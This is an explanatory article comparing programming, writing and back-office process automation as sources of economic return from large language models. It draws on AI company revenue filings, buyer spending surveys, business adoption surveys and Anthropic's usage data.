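# Business process automation, programming and writing as sources of economic return from large language models

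## What is being compared, and what counts as a return?

A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that reads and produces language and computer code. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to these models, and other firms pay for it in the hope of cheaper or better work. Much of that work falls into three kinds: programming, writing, and routine business processes such as paying invoices, settling claims, running payroll and answering customers. Analysts disagree about which of the three brings the largest economic return. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good part of it arises because people count different things as a return.

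### The three uses

A business process is a repeated sequence of steps by which an organisation handles a case. For example, a supplier emails an invoice as a PDF to a manufacturer's accounts department. A model extracts the supplier's name, the order number, the amount and the tax. Other software compares these with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. If everything agrees, it posts the invoice to the ledger and schedules the payment. If the supplier billed for 120 valves but the warehouse counted 100, the case becomes an exception, which the automated process cannot settle and must pass to a person. Most work of this sort is done in the back office, the administrative side of a business that customers rarely see.

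In a programming example, a customer complains that an online shop's refunds leave out the delivery charge. A model equipped to work on software finds the refund calculation in the shop's code, changes two lines, runs the shop's tests and submits the change to a programmer, who approves it or sends it back.

A simple example of writing is an accountant's letter telling a client that a tax return will be late. The accountant types three facts into a chat window, softens one paragraph of the resulting draft and signs the letter.

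Business process automation, programming and writing all involve producing text, so the most useful way to separate them is by what the firm has at the end: a closed case, changed software, or a text for somebody to read. By that rule, customer service is a business process. A reply to "where is my parcel?" is prose, but the firm wants the request closed, and thousands of similar requests go through the same steps. Marketing copy counts as writing because the firm wants a text for people to read. A model that writes a program to post invoices every night is harder to classify, and such cases may become common enough to blur the categories.

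### Models, tokens and prices

People usually use a model through a chat window. A company that wants a model inside its accounting system connects the two through an API, an interface that lets the company's software send requests to the model directly. An agent is a model that plans and carries out several steps with software tools. A coding agent writes, runs and corrects software, as in the refund example.

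AI companies measure use in tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word. Input tokens are the text that goes into the model, and output tokens are the text it produces. Many models also generate reasoning before they answer that the user never sees. OpenAI bills those hidden tokens as output, so a two-line reply can cost much more than its visible text alone would.

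Providers charge in two basic ways. Under metered use, the buyer pays by the token, so the fee depends on the amount of text and not on what the work is worth to the buyer. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, a model for long coding and office tasks, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. It also gives the example of a one-hour coding session on the slightly more expensive Opus 5, which uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and comes to 70.5 cents, including eight cents for running time. Processing a one-page invoice might take 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, or about 1.4 cents at Opus 5.5 prices. These invoice token counts are invented, but they are plausible if the model reasons little.

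Under a subscription, the buyer pays a fixed amount per user for a usage allowance. Anthropic combines subscription and metered pricing by setting five-hour and weekly limits and selling usage credits on top. On its Pro plan, subscribers can use the Fable model only by spending credits. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects the subscription to disappear as customers hand more work to agents. With metered pricing, the buyer bears the risk of heavy use, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back because of their bills. A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill, as OpenAI points out, because one model may use many more tokens than another on the same task.

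### Automation before language models

Firms were trying to make business processes cheaper long before large language models were available. One standard method for large companies was outsourcing, or paying an outside firm to run a process, often in a country with lower wages. Robotic process automation came next. This software repeats fixed clicks and rules on the same screens a clerk would use, and does not interpret language.

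The British mobile phone operator O2 went through both stages. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes how the company began moving back-office work to India in 2004. By 2009 the equivalent of 375 full-time staff did the work there and 50 in Britain. The savings then ran out because little work remained to move, Indian wages were rising, and monthly volume had grown from about 400,000 transactions to more than a million. The contract paid the outsourcing firm largely by the hour, so the firm had no reason to make each transaction cheaper.

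In 2010 O2 ran a two-week trial of software robots on two simple, frequent jobs: moving a customer's number to a new SIM card, and applying a credit to an account. O2's IT department automated the SIM job with conventional workflow software in about the same time, but this required professional developers. O2 projected a net benefit of nearly £1 million over three years from the robots and none from the workflow software. It also offered its outsourcing firm a share of the gains if the firm automated the work. The firm studied the idea for six months and declined, because it made its money mainly from the difference in wages.

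By April 2015 O2 had more than 160 robots, which handled about 35 percent of its back-office transactions. The outsourcing firm still had about 250 people working on the processes that O2 had not automated.

The method was appealing because it left existing systems unchanged. The computer scientist van der Aalst, in *Process Mining and RPA*, called it "the poor man's workflow management solution", cheap enough to use on routine work that had not been worth automating before. Even so, O2 automated a process only if doing so would save at least three full-time staff.

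The need for explicit rules also limited what robots could automate. A robot needs a rule to treat "St. Louis" and "Saint Louis" as the same place, which a clerk already knows. When customers preordered the same iPhone several times, O2's robots shipped them several phones, and staff had to write "common sense" rules that nobody had needed while people did the job. Free text was harder still. Invoices often arrive as PDFs or scanned images in layouts that vary by supplier, and *From Chaos to Automation* (2025) argues that robotic process automation platforms lack the means to process such documents well. In most offices, a few common kinds of case make up most of the volume, and the rest is spread across many rare kinds. Writing rules paid off for the common kinds, and people continued to handle the rare ones.

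*Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues, 2024) describes two costly attempts at automation, based on interviews with managers at a hospital and at a large company that sells to other businesses. The hospital spent about 18 months on a robot that could deal with one insurer and one department. It saved about a fifth of one person's working time, and changes to insurers' websites kept breaking it. The company's robot handled invoices with 60 percent accuracy at first and needed six months of repairs to reach 95 percent. Only about half of the other processes the company wanted to automate looked feasible.

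These accounts reach different conclusions, and both need some discounting. Blue Prism, which sold O2 its robots, sponsored the O2 research, and Wornow and colleagues were proposing a replacement built on language models. But both accounts agree that fixed rules work well on frequent, uniform cases and badly on everything else.

### Four measures of return

Several different sums can describe the invoice robot project. The company paid the robot's vendor $150,000 and consultants another $100,000. It also assigned three of its own staff to connect the robot to existing systems, and later kept two people watching the robot because one wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars. With the robot, five people did the work that had taken twenty. Wornow and colleagues report that the company still decided against automating anything else this way.

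*Vendor revenue* is what AI companies receive, the counterpart of the $150,000. It is the easiest of the four to find because companies publish it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026. Revenue shows what buyers were willing to pay, but not whether what they bought was worth the price.

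*Buyers' spending* is larger because it includes more than the model's fee. The largest other item is often integration cost, which is the cost of connecting a model to a firm's data, software and rules, and of maintaining those connections. Firms also pay for staff time spent on checking. Some of the money reaches the AI company through an intermediary, as when a firm uses Claude through a cloud provider that sends the invoice.

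*Buyer's return* is the cost saved or income gained by the firm that uses the model, minus everything the firm spends to achieve it. MIT Sloan's *How to find the right business use cases for generative AI* uses a "cost equation" to compare the cost of using the model with the cost of carrying on as before. The cost of using the model includes fees, adapting it until it is accurate enough for the task, and catching and repairing its errors. The result depends heavily on how much error the task can tolerate. Advertising copy can still work with a clumsy phrase, but medical work needs somebody to check it, and the cost of checking may cancel out the saving. An hour saved by a programmer or clerk is worth money to the firm only if the firm uses that hour for something else or stops paying for it.

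A firm can state its return as a sum of money or as a ratio to what it spent, and the ratio depends on the period it covers. For O2, Lacity and colleagues report a return of 650 to 800 percent over three years. The journal version of the study, *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), reports annual returns of up to 200 percent. The second figure looks much lower mainly because it covers one year instead of three.

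*Gain to the whole economy* adds the gains and losses of everyone else, including customers. At O2, calls from customers chasing a late request fell by more than 80 percent a year. O2 saved the cost of answering those calls, but the time customers saved doesn't appear in any accounts. The fee a buyer pays an AI company is a cost to the buyer and income to the company, so across the economy only the resources used up in providing the service count as a loss.

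An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose an insurer uses models for a year for business process automation, programming and writing, and the AI company keeps half of the fees as profit. Figures are in thousands of dollars, except for the return per dollar.

| | Programming | Claims handling | Client letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees to the AI company (vendor revenue) | 400 | 60 | 20 |
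| All spending by the insurer, fees included | 500 | 400 | 25 |
| Value of staff time saved | 900 | 1,100 | 75 |
| Insurer's return | 400 | 700 | 50 |
| Insurer's return per dollar spent | $0.80 | $1.75 | $2.00 |
| Gain to customers from faster service | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| AI company's profit | 200 | 30 | 10 |
| Gain to the whole economy | 600 | 930 | 60 |

In the same year at the same insurer, the ranking of programming, claims handling and letter writing depends on whose return is counted and how. Programming brings the AI company the most revenue, more than six times as much as claims handling. The insurer gains most from claims handling. Letter writing produces a small total gain but the highest return per dollar.

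The bottom row also rests on the unstated assumption that the claims staff whose time the insurer saved move to equally useful work elsewhere. If they sat idle for the year, the insurer's return would be the same, but the $1.1 million would no longer count as a benefit to the economy, and the economy's gain of $930,000 would become a loss of $170,000.

### The competing positions

Four positions run through the debate, and none of them puts writing first.

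- Programming, which already leads in vendor revenue, will remain the largest source of return.
- Process automation will overtake programming, because far more people do routine office work than write software.
- The two will merge as coding agents take on office work as well, a direction that fits Anthropic's stated aim, in Franzen's account, of taking Claude beyond writing code to assignments that last for weeks.
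- Neither will pay its buyers soon, because integration, checking and metered bills will absorb most of what the models save.

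## Which uses bring in the revenue of AI companies?

Most analysts think programming earns AI companies more than process automation or writing does. They are probably right, but the large AI companies don't publish their revenue by use, so the evidence is indirect and comes from how customers pay, what a few products earn, and what buyers report in surveys. The fullest source is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on October 26 for a planned sale of shares.

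### How Anthropic divides its revenue

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, with about $13.1 billion from metered use and $3.2 billion from subscriptions, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Metered use made up 80% of the total, down from 83% in 2025. Subscription revenue comes from both individuals on the Pro and Max plans and companies on the Team and Enterprise plans, and Anthropic doesn't separate them.

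A week later the company filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added the third quarter. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that revenue for the quarter was $17.0 billion, compared with $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Revenue grew despite price cuts and discounts, which reduced it by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, gives $26.3 billion in metered revenue and $6.9 billion in subscription revenue for the first nine months, so the proportions hardly changed as the company grew.

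How customers pay is a poor guide to what they use the model for. A programmer can run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a subscription or pay for it by the token. An insurer whose claims software calls Claude through the API also pays by the token, as does a start-up that resells Claude inside its own programming tool.

Anthropic also breaks down its revenue by sales channel and customer size. The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 percent of first-half revenue (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO*). According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months contributed 74 percent of revenue in that period, and about 40 million smaller customers contributed the rest. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies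 by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but these payments made up less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses in the third quarter (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*).

None of these accounts of the prospectus breaks revenue down by use, though several cover it in detail. Anthropic itself may not know the exact split, because many of its customers are software firms that build Claude into their own products. Spellbook, for example, sells contract review to lawyers. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing legal product. Before the move, Anthropic would have recorded Spellbook's payments as ordinary model use, the same as payments for a programming tool or a claims system.

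Some of the revenue comes from none of the three uses. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months, or around $2 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of it to distillation, in which someone queries a model a huge number of times to train another model on the answers.

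### What one user spends

The prospectus contains one comparison between users and non-users of the coding agent, for Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organisations. In the third quarter of 2026, Enterprise users without Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5 percent of Enterprise users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or up to about $1,500 a month.

The 20-fold ratio applies only to the top 5 percent of Claude Code users, so it doesn't show that coding brings in 20 times as much as everything else, though some reports come close to saying so. The summary at the head of 华尔街见闻's article omits "top 5 percent" and gives the ratio for Claude Code users in general, although the article itself has it right. Other reports write "customers" where Anthropic counts users. A customer is usually an organisation and may have thousands of users, so $75 a month,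 the figure for a user who doesn't use Claude Code, would be implausibly low for a customer such as a bank.

Even when quoted correctly, the comparison is between the top of one group and the average of another. Anthropic doesn't give the average for all Claude Code users or the number of people in each group, and coding's share of revenue depends on both. To see how much that share could vary, suppose a company has 1,000 Enterprise users, those without Claude Code spend $70 a month each, and the top 5 percent of those with it spend $1,400 each.

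- If 200 people have Claude Code and all but the top 10 of them spend $70 like their colleagues, Claude Code users account for 33 percent of the company's bill.
- If 500 people have it and all but the top 25 spend $400, Claude Code users account for 87 percent.

Both cases fit what Anthropic has published. Even the right percentage would measure spending by programmers, which isn't quite the same as spending on programming, since people also use Claude Code to write documentation or analyse data.

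The comparison is weaker still as evidence about process automation. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, concludes that most office users who don't write code spend very little. That is a fair description of people who use the model themselves, but a system that reads invoices overnight calls the model through the API with no such user, so its cost appears in neither group.

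The revenue from such a system may be quite small, though. At the illustrative 1.4 cents per invoice used earlier, 50,000 invoices a month would bring Anthropic about $700, roughly half of what it gets from one very heavy user of Claude Code. A process with longer documents or more reasoning would cost several times as much.

### What Claude Code earns

A more direct measure is the revenue of Claude Code. AI companies often report annualised revenue, which is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports revenue of more than $2.5 billion a year for Claude Code, compared with $14 billion for Anthropic as a whole in February 2026. On those figures, Claude Code made up about 18 percent of the company's revenue.

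Programming's true share was very likely higher, because firms that make other coding tools buy Claude through the API, but how much higher is hard to say. The $2.5 billion figure for Claude Code is also out of date. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note from June, still used it, with the words "and growing", when Anthropic's total had already passed $47 billion. Sacra estimates that the total had reached $80 billion by the end of October. Dividing the old Claude Code figure by one of these newer totals would give a coding share of 3 to 5 percent, which would be wrong because the two numbers come from different dates.

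Both analysts still treat coding as central to the business. Patience attributes growth in early 2026 mainly to adoption by large companies and to Claude Code. PitchBook lists Anthropic's reliance on coding as a risk, since its revenue would suffer if companies' demand for coding levelled off or spread across specialised tools before other uses had grown. These are informed judgements, but neither analyst had a breakdown of revenue by use.

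### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI has put off any public offering until 2027, so its financial figures come from executives and unnamed sources. Its revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that this was almost three times the figure of a year earlier.

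The only revenue breakdown available is between businesses and consumers. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that business customers passed 50 percent of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter, and credits coding agents, the GPT-5.6 Sol model and ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks. Blake gives no amount for either programming or office work. *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI is using its coding agent, Codex, to compete with Anthropic for business customers. OpenAI evidently regards programming as a good way to win these customers, who may go on to buy other things.

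In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, citing people familiar with the finances, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. By November the figure had fallen to about $50 billion, which Blake attributes partly to different accounting. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that it then stayed there, with the quarter running almost 20 percent below OpenAI's own projections. The third-quarter total fits the lower figure better. At a pace of $70 billion a year, September would have brought in $5.8 billion, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August combined. September's sales would then have been nearly triple the average of the previous two months.

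Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic gives some indirect evidence about which uses bring in revenue. In 2025 Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion, while OpenAI's was $13.07 billion, according to press reports cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was ahead, with revenue of $17.0 billion against OpenAI's $10 billion. INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch* explains that the companies count revenue differently. Anthropic books the full price customers pay through cloud marketplaces and records the marketplaces' cut as an expense, while OpenAI books only what it keeps after paying Microsoft. Anthropic would probably still be ahead if it used OpenAI's method. If the marketplaces handled 48 percent of its third-quarter sales, as they did in the first half, and kept a fifth of that money, which is a guess, its revenue would be about $15.4 billion.

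A company that sells mainly to businesses and developers has overtaken, in revenue, one whose chat service has more than a billion weekly users. This suggests that work pays better than private chat, where a lot of everyday writing happens. It doesn't show whether programming or process automation brings in more, because both are work.

Google's and Microsoft's model revenue is harder to assign to particular uses, because both companies sell models inside much larger products. Google builds its Gemini models into Search, Android and the Workspace office programs. Workspace customers pay one price for email, storage, documents and the model, and any division of that price is an accounting choice. Sacra reports that the Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, but many of them pay nothing, and the total doesn't show what the others are paying for. Microsoft has separate assistants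 for coding (GitHub Copilot) and office work (Microsoft 365 Copilot), which makes it useful for comparing the two uses, but estimating revenue from subscriber numbers would still require guessing at discounts and bundles.

Adding the companies' revenues together would count some of the same money more than once. When a firm buys Claude through Microsoft's or Google's cloud, Anthropic books the sale, and the cloud company takes a fee and may also rent Anthropic the computers that run the model.

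### What buyers report spending

The most-quoted ranking by use is based on what buyers spend. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, estimated that companies spent $7.3 billion in 2025 on "departmental AI", meaning products made for the work of one department, and that $4.0 billion of this went to coding. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* gives the amounts for the next three departments. In the table, the last row is the remainder, and the last column roughly matches the departments with the three uses.

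| Department | Spending in 2025 | Share | Closest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | $4.0 billion | 55% | Programming |
| IT operations | $730 million | 10% | Mostly business processes |
| Marketing | $660 million | 9% | Mostly writing |
| Customer success | $630 million | 9% | Business processes |
| All others | about $1.3 billion | 18% | Mixed |

Spending on coding had grown sevenfold in a year. SaaStr calls the other departments "just earlier" on the same path. That may be right, but one year's figures cannot establish it.

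Menlo has a stake in the answer because it is an investor in Anthropic, as Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out. Menlo put Anthropic's share of the coding market, its strongest, at 54 percent, and its share of all company spending on language models at 40 percent. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of chief information officers by another venture capital firm, gave OpenAI about 56 percent of their spending on models. If both were right about the same market, only about 4 percent would be left for Google and everyone else. The two firms must have asked different people or counted different things, and it is reasonable to allow for at least as much error in Menlo's split by department.

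Menlo's sample may also miss some spending on back-office automation. Menlo combined its own data on companies' revenue with a November 2025 survey of 495 decision-makers in the United States, but American firms have outsourced a good deal of their back-office work to other countries. If an outsourcing firm in India or the Philippines buys a model to process an American insurer's claims, the insurer's managers may not know about it and won't report it as their own AI spending.

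The estimate is also a year old, and this market changes quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than twice Menlo's figure for all departmental AI in 2025.

A bigger difficulty is that the $7.3 billion covers only departmental products, about a fifth of company spending on generative AI. Menlo's total was $37 billion, according to stateofai.pages.dev, which summarises the report. The marketing row is a poor guide to what writing earns, because much of the writing that office workers do with a model goes through general chat assistants, which belong to no single department.

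Automation that firms build themselves is probably missing as well. Menlo Ventures divides the $37 billion into applications, which took more than half, and infrastructure. A manufacturer that buys ready-made invoice-processing software is paying for an application. If its own staff build the same thing with an API, the fees to the AI company look like infrastructure spending, and the staff's wages don't count as AI spending at all.

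IT operations and customer success together came to about $1.4 billion, or $2.6 billion if everything in the "all others" row was process automation too. Coding came to $4.0 billion, so process automation would need another $1.4 billion to $2.6 billion of self-built systems to match it. Infrastructure spending was at most $18.5 billion, so between 7 and 14 percent of it would be enough, which is not an implausible share. Some firms also build their own programming tools through an API, and that spending would add to coding's total. Payments from makers of coding products to AI companies should not be added, because they come out of the $4.0 billion and would be counted twice.

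### Who collects the money for process automation

AI companies' revenue can also understate process automation because other firms collect most of what customers pay for it. Salesforce sells software for managing customers, ServiceNow sells software that routes requests inside a company, and UiPath sells robotic process automation. All three now offer agents built on language models. Newer firms sell agents that only answer customers. Only the revenue from agents is relevant here, because much of the three older companies' total sales comes from databases, forms and software robots that would exist without language models. Even the agent revenue overlaps with the revenue of the AI companies whose models the agents run on.

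In a hypothetical case, a firm charges an online shop $1 for every customer request its AI agent closes, and spends 10 cents of that on tokens. After ten million requests, the shop would report spending $10 million on AI customer service, but the AI company would have received $1 million. Anthropic sells Claude Code as a finished product, so it keeps the whole price except any cut that a cloud marketplace takes. A dollar spent on programming can therefore bring Anthropic almost ten times as much revenue as a dollar spent on customer service in this example.

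Programming has middlemen too. Cursor, for example, sells a coding tool that has run on models from several companies, and one version was built on a Chinese model that its developer gives away. So the difference is one of degree, and it may shrink if AI companies succeed in selling their own finished office products, such as Anthropic's Cowork.

Consultants also receive part of the money spent on process automation. Sacra reports that the accounting and consulting firm PwC packages Claude into its work for clients, and it describes consultants as the route to larger projects such as redesigning finance and insurance processes. A client that pays for such a project is buying process automation, but most of the money pays people for integration work rather than for use of a model.

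### How far the figures support a ranking

When American companies bought AI products for particular departments in 2025, they spent more than five times as much on programming as on either customer service or IT operations. Neither Menlo's financial stake in Anthropic nor ordinary survey error is likely to explain all of so large a gap. Claude Code's prominence in Anthropic's growth and OpenAI's use of Codex to win business customers suggest that programming is also ahead in 2026.

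It is less certain that programming leads process automation as a whole. Self-built systems could plausibly fill the gap between $4.0 billion and $2.6 billion, but outsiders can only guess at how large those systems are. Writing can't be ranked on this evidence, because it accounts for some of the revenue from nearly every chat assistant subscription but no company charges for it separately.

Any ranking of these uses by revenue may change. Lorica warns that a product's first customers often don't resemble the wider market, and that software developers have been unusually keen buyers of AI, so their demand may be a poor guide to what insurers will pay for handling claims. Buyers are also signing shorter contracts. In Battery Ventures' *State of Enterprise Tech Spending* (2026), technology executives said that 55 percent of their companies' contracts had historically run for 25 to 36 months,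 compared with 25 percent now. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by use and make no multi-year commitment. By Sacra's figures, the company had $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract at the end of September, less than it earned in the third quarter.

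## What do businesses use language models for?

Surveys and usage records show more than revenue figures about what businesses do with language models, but survey estimates differ even on how many firms use AI. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) put the share at 46.6 percent as early as January. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, nearly nine in ten of the 1,719 respondents said that their organisation used AI. Each survey counts something different, so the figures conflict less than they appear to.

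### Why the adoption counts differ

The Census Bureau has the best sample. According to a poster published by the National Academies, its survey covers about 1.2 million American businesses with employees, divided into six panels, and asks each to respond every 12 weeks for a year. The main question is whether the business used AI in the past two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent said yes in the surveys from December 2025 to May 2026.

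Until November 2025 the bureau asked firms about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a plumbing firm whose bookkeeper used a model to chase late payments could reasonably have said no. The bureau now asks about AI in any business function. About 10 percent of firms were saying yes to the old question when the bureau dropped it, and an average of about 18 percent said yes to the new one by the end of the year. This jump doesn't mean that the number of firms using AI nearly doubled in a few months. TechInformed, a trade publication, notes that the bureau considered the change in wording large enough to start a new data series. Both questions also cover AI of any kind, including older machine learning and voice recognition, so the share of firms using language models must be somewhat lower.

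The Census Bureau's headline figure counts a shop with three employees the same as a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Suppose a town has 98 firms with five employees each and two firms with 1,000 each, and only the two large firms use AI. Those two are 2 percent of the town's firms but employ about 80 percent of its workers. If a third of their staff use AI, a survey of the town's workers would find that about 27 percent do.

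Surveys of workers give higher figures for AI use than surveys of firms. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. Some of these people probably work for firms that told the Census Bureau they didn't use AI, because whoever filled in the form didn't know what colleagues were doing. The Federal Reserve lists this among the reasons surveys differ, along with the possibility that some respondents give answers they think sound good.

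Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to companies, measures AI use by what its customers buy instead of asking them. It had argued for nearly a year that the old Census question missed a lot of use, and the higher figure from the new question suggests it was partly right. Ramp's own figure was still more than twice the Census one. Its customers are not a random sample of American firms and may well be quicker than most to buy new software. Any spending on AI, however small, also counts as use. But Ramp's method misses firms whose staff use only free tools.

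McKinsey's figure is the highest partly because its respondents answer for their whole organisation. If one team in a company of 20,000 people uses a model, the respondent can truthfully say that the company uses AI.

| Source | Who or what it counts | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | US firms with employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | about 25% |
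| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | The same, weighted by employees | AI in any business function | 32% |
| Federal Reserve, Nov 2025 | US workers | Generative AI for work | 41% |
| Ramp, Jan 2026 | Ramp's business customers | Paying for AI | 46.6% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees | AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| McKinsey, Aug 2026 | Respondents, on behalf of their organisations | AI anywhere in the organisation | nearly 90% |

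The Census figures are the most useful of these for judging returns because they also give some idea of where and how widely firms use AI. In May 2026, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector, which includes software publishers, reported using AI, compared with 33.9 percent in finance and insurance and about 14 percent in retail. Finance and insurance firms do a lot of back-office work, so their high rate is encouraging for process automation, but a bank could also report using AI because its programmers use a coding agent.

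*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of firms that use AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions covered by the bureau's supplementary questions. These functions include finance, human resources and customer service, but firms most commonly used AI in sales.

### How Anthropic sorts its traffic

Surveys record whether a firm uses AI in a given function, but not how much. The most detailed public evidence on the amount of use comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people and companies do with Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) was the first in the series to include API traffic as well as chat. It uses a random sample of a million API records from August 2025, each consisting of one request and the model's response.

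Claude itself matches each anonymised record to a job task, such as "modifying software to correct errors", from the thousands listed in O\*NET, a database of American occupations. Anthropic then adds up the tasks by broad occupational group. Most of the tasks under "computer and mathematical" involve coding. "Office and administrative support" is the closest match to business processes, because it includes the work of billing clerks, payroll clerks and customer service representatives. Some process work falls under other groups, such as that of insurance claims adjusters, who belong to "business and financial operations".

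This method classifies requests by task, regardless of who asked or why. A payroll clerk's request for a spreadsheet formula will probably count as computer work. If a coding agent writes a program that posts invoices every night, writing the program also counts as computer work. If the finished program never calls Claude, the invoices it posts don't appear in the data. The method therefore tends to understate models' role in business processes.

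### Coding and office work on the API

In August 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 44 percent of the API sample, and office and administrative tasks about 10 percent. Adding the whole business and financial group would bring office work to only about 13 percent. Appel and colleagues also grouped the records by topic, without using the list of occupations. Most of the 15 largest topics were about software. The largest of the others were marketing and other professional writing, at 4.7 percent of traffic, and processing business and recruitment data, at 1.9 percent. Since office tasks came to about 10 percent, most of them must have been spread across many smaller topics.

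Office work then grew faster than coding for a few months. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Economic primitives*, the January edition of the Index, that by November 2025 the office share had risen to 13 percent and the computer share to 46 percent. The ratio of coding records to office records fell from 4.4 in August to 3.5 in November. Anthropic thinks the office share rose because firms were automating routine work such as email management, document processing and scheduling. That seems likely, but two samples three months apart are weak evidence of a trend, and a few large customers could have caused the change.

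Anthropic (2026) reported that coding's share of API traffic had grown further by February 2026, as programmers moved from the chat window to Claude Code, which sends its requests through the API. Some automated business work was also growing quickly. Sales outreach, which includes researching possible customers and drafting emails to them, and automated trading and market monitoring each at least doubled their share of API traffic between November and February. Anthropic also describes customer service, including automated help with payments and bills, as common in the API data.

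The evidence that coding moved away from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, is less clear. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40 percent of conversations there in March 2025 to 34 percent in November, but were at 35 percent in February. The February edition also reports that the share fell by 18 percent since August, when it was 36 percent. That would leave about 30 percent, not 35, so the two figures must use different definitions or one of them is wrong. The growth of Claude Code on the API doesn't depend on either figure.

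Counting records also distorts the comparison between coding and office work, in two opposite directions. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and the Index labels each one separately. If fixing a bug takes 40 requests and reading an invoice takes one, the bug counts 40 times as much, even though each is one finished job. Office work would therefore have a larger share if the Index counted finished jobs. But Anthropic charges by the token, and coding responses are longer. In the August 2025 sample, the average computer task produced about 45 percent more output than the average office task, so coding's lead over office work would probably be larger in tokens than in records.

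### How much of the work firms delegate

Appel and colleagues classified 77 percent of the API records as "automation", compared with about half of the conversations on Claude.ai. Anthropic's definition of automation includes "directive" use, where someone gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little discussion. It also includes "feedback loops", where the person sends corrections as the work goes along, such as asking for an email and then for a friendlier version. The 77 percent therefore includes work that businesses did not fully delegate to Claude. Another 12 percent of the records were "augmentation", such as asking for an explanation or working on a text together, and the rest fitted neither category.

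Even a purely directive record shows only that Claude did one step without help. An insurer might have Claude extract the policy number and amount from a claim form, then have a clerk check both before paying. The record would look fully automated because it wouldn't include the clerk's work. Some records also come from the middle of a longer session, so a person may have given instructions that the record doesn't include.

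The 77 percent figure is also out of date. Anthropic's February 2026 data showed a sharp fall in the automation share of API traffic. The fall may come from a change in the mix of work on the API, so it doesn't show that firms took back tasks they had delegated. If more of the traffic came from people working out solutions with Claude, which counts as augmentation, the automation share would drop even if firms kept delegating invoices and claims as before. Directive use in Claude.ai chats has also fluctuated, rising from 27 percent of conversations in January 2025 to 39 percent in August, then falling to 32 percent in November.

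### Writing in the chat window

Writing is much more common in chat than on the API. In the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic classified conversations from chat and the office product Cowork by what Claude produced instead of by occupation. About a third produced written work such as documents and presentations, about a sixth produced code and other technical work, and roughly another third produced explanations, advice and similar replies.

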